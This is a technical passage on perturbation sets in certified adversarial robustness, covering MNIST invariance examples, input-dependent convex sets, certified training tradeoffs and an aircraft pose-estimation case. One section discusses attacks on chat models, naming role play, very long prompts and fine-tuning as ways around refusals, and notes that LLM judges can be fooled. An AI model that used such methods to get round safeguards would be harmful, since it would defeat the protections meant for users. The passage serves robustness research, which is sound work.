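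A perturbation set can also be too large. If it contains an image that people would label differently from the original, a model robust on the whole set gets that image wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such images invariance-based adversarial examples, because the model's answer stays the same when it should change.

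They made these images from MNIST digits. For each digit, their program looks for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moves the original towards it within the permitted limit. In the few-pixel version, it groups the differing pixels into clusters and adds only some of the clusters to keep the change small. The successful few-pixel changes altered 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

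Forty people then labelled the images, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The table gives the success rate on 100 digits for each kind of change. For images whose most common human label had changed, the last two columns show how often a model gave the new label.

| Change | Success rate | Ordinary model agrees with people | Model trained against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 agrees |
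|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (ℓ0) | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

Even at the usual MNIST radius of 0.3, about a fifth of these digits have an image in their surrounding set that most people read as another digit. The true share may be higher, because the program can miss such images. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand, 26% of the attempts succeeded at a radius of 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

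A limit of 0.4 is so harmful because it lets the adversary raise a black background pixel from 0 to 0.4 and lower a white stroke pixel from 1 to 0.6. A newly drawn stroke is then two-thirds as bright as what remains of the old one.

Even a correct proof of robustness gives no protection here. One model was proven to keep the right label on 87% of test digits for every change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically produced images, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-edited images, they matched on 12%.

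Such a model can still score well on the test set, because MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8. If the pixels all start at 0 or 1, changing each by up to 0.4 doesn't affect that count. A model that relies on the count can therefore be very robust, even though the count has little to do with the digit's shape.

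One remedy is to use a smaller radius. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people and changes of 32/255 turned one class into another, so the usual 8/255 is below both. But a small ball also excludes heavy blur and other harmless changes. On MNIST, even models trained with a radius below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary model on images whose correct label had been changed by perturbations of 0.3 or more. These models were too stable even well outside the set they had been trained on.

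A better-shaped set could avoid this compromise, but finding one is hard. If a distance always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any new input, since it would be closest to the example of its own class. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

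Muthukumar and colleagues propose a convex set whose shape depends on the input. They call a direction u unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the correct label, and let g(u) be the distance at which this happens. The threat of a change δ is the largest value, over all unsafe directions of length 1, of

max(δ·u, 0) / g(u).

The set contains every change whose threat is at most ε. Each unsafe direction u contributes one linear inequality, δ·u ≤ εg(u), so the set is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. If ε is below 1, the set contains no change that alters the label. If δ alters the label and u is its direction, the label changes within the length of δ along u, so g(u) is at most that length and the threat is at least 1.

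Suppose an image has two pixels, the only unsafe change is brightening the second, and the label changes after an increase of 0.3. With ε = 0.5, the second pixel may rise by at most 0.15, but it may fall freely, and the first pixel may take any value. A norm ball that excluded the same unsafe images would also have to limit how far the second pixel falls and how far the first pixel moves.

The exact version requires knowing where the correct label changes, which is again the original task. Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training pictures of other classes, so the argument above no longer guarantees that every label in the set is correct. They report that on ImageNet the estimated sets include strong noise, blur and compression but exclude changes that alter the label. They could also adapt AutoAttack to these sets, because attacks can project onto a convex set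 efficiently.

### Inputs that nobody can produce

A convex set that encloses every input that real changes can produce usually also contains impossible inputs, such as the double images made by blending two rotated photographs. A proof of robustness over the whole set still covers the real changes, but attempts to prove it fail more often.

Luo and colleagues' study of an aircraft system shows that success rates can fall as a hull grows. They pasted a vehicle or a person into overhead photographs of a parked aircraft and took the convex hull of the original and several altered versions. The hull also contains impossible blends, such as pictures with several half-transparent vehicles. When the pasted objects overlapped the aircraft, Luo and colleagues verified 74.1% of the cases with two altered pictures, 65.1% with three and 50.4% with four. When the objects stood clear of it, the rate fell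 only from 88.5% to 85.5%. Each extra picture adds a real situation as well as new blends, so the impossible blends explain at most part of the decline.

Training a model to be robust to inputs the adversary cannot produce can make the model worse. Suppose the adversary may change only one pixel of the two-pixel frog image (0.5, 0.5), by up to 0.1, and a real truck image lies at (0.54, 0.54). The images the adversary can reach form a plus sign around the frog, and a classifier can label all of them and the truck correctly. But the plus sign's convex hull contains (0.54, 0.54), so a classifier that is robust on the hull must label the truck a frog.

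In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) compared certified training with adversarial training and tested both with attacks. On CIFAR-10, certified training raised the error on unaltered pictures by up to 25 percentage points and the error under attack by up to 15. On Tiny ImageNet, the increases reached 35 and 20 points. The exception was MNIST with ℓ∞ changes, where the best certified method did better under attack.

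This is evidence by analogy, because the input sets in these comparisons were exact norm balls and the impossible points were combinations of activations that the relaxed ReLUs allow.

Another of their experiments uses a set closer to the plus sign. The adversary could move along any one of k perpendicular directions chosen at random, which makes the set a union of k segments. The disadvantage of certified training grew with k, up to 15 points on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 5 under attack. De Bartolomeis and colleagues link this to sets that point more directly at another class and to more ReLUs that can switch on or off within the set. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from the harm of including blends of the k directions.

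Training on inputs that the real attack couldn't produce doesn't always hurt a model. Training with adversarial pixel noise made networks easier to certify against shifts, and networks trained on blends of synonyms resisted attacks that used real words. The right measure of a convex set used in training is therefore the finished model's accuracy on real inputs, both altered and unaltered.

### Chat models and aircraft cameras

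Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that for chat models, both the perturbation set and the property the output must have are hard to define.

An attacker on an image classifier must leave the picture's content intact, because a cat photograph turned into a dog photograph should get a new label. A norm ball roughly approximates that requirement. Rando and colleagues regard robustness on a norm ball as necessary but not sufficient, and useful for comparing methods. A chat model, however, should never give certain harmful answers, whatever the prompt, so its attacker has no reason to stay near any particular text. The attacker can use role play, very long prompts or, with access to the weights, further training.

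The output property is just as unclear. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but that model makes mistakes and may be open to attack too. It is also unclear which successes should count. An attacker who asks the model to repeat a harmful text may succeed without revealing any new weakness.

Researchers could impose a limit anyway, for example by allowing only a prefix of fixed length. The field has mostly avoided such limits, and one defence is that it is finally studying real attackers instead of toy problems. Rando and colleagues accept that loosely defined attacks are worth demonstrating when the danger is clear. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrower, exactly defined problems, but note that even robustness on norm balls remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. Precision is not enough, though, since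 a small ball around each token's embedding is a precise set that leaves out almost every rewording.

Exact sets are more useful for components that measure something physical. The aircraft system, which Luo and colleagues developed with support from Boeing, has to report a position and an orientation, so its designers can state the permitted error in degrees and units of length. Luo and colleagues permitted a rotation error of 15 degrees about each axis and verified 88.5% of cases for brightness changes of up to 2 of 255 levels, and 87.4% for contrast changes of up to 1%.

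Those ranges are tiny compared with the difference between sun and cloud. The conversion from the network's output to the aircraft's pose is also approximate. When Luo and colleagues tested extreme combinations of the errors they allowed in the network's output, 99.7% gave an acceptable pose. A stricter conversion raised this to 99.99% but lowered the verified share for brightness from 88.5% to 57.6%. An engineer can learn from the specification which brightness changes the proof covers and how much remains to be done, though it doesn't make the system safe in all weather.

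### Checking a published claim

Someone reading a claim of certified robustness can learn a lot from a few pictures, without running a verifier.

The midpoint test averages two inputs that the adversary may submit. If the adversary couldn't submit the average, as with two rotated copies of a photograph, the true set isn't convex. The paper should then explain whether its proof covers a convex set that encloses the true one, splits the range of angles into pieces, or treats the angle as the input.

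Finding that the midpoint of one pair of images is reachable doesn't prove convexity. Suppose a control t from 0 to 1 produces the two-pixel image (t, 3t² − 2t³). The midpoint of the end images is (0.5, 0.5), which the control produces at t = 0.5. But the midpoint of the images at t = 0 and t = 0.5 is (0.25, 0.25), which the control can't produce, because the second pixel is about 0.156 when the first is 0.25. It is best to try several pairs, some far apart and some close together.

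One can test whether the set is large enough by making changes with the actual camera or software and checking that each result lies inside the set. For a box, this means comparing every pixel with its limits. Raising the contrast by 10% takes a pixel from level 200 to 220, so a proof for changes of up to 8 levels doesn't cover that change. As with learned sets, a larger random sample gives a tighter limit on how many further changes from the same source can fall outside.

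Looking at extreme points shows whether the set is too large. Random extreme points are a poor choice because in a norm ball they usually look like the original with noise. A better choice is the point in the set nearest to a picture from another class. For a box, clipping each pixel of that picture to the allowed range gives this point. People who haven't seen the original should then say what the resulting image shows. If they name the other class, the set is too large, because a model that is robust on the whole set is wrong about that image.

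The images between the extremes are also worth checking, because images with the same label need not form a convex set. For example, the two-pixel images (0, 1) and (1, 0) both show an edge between dark and light, but their midpoint is a uniform grey with no edge.
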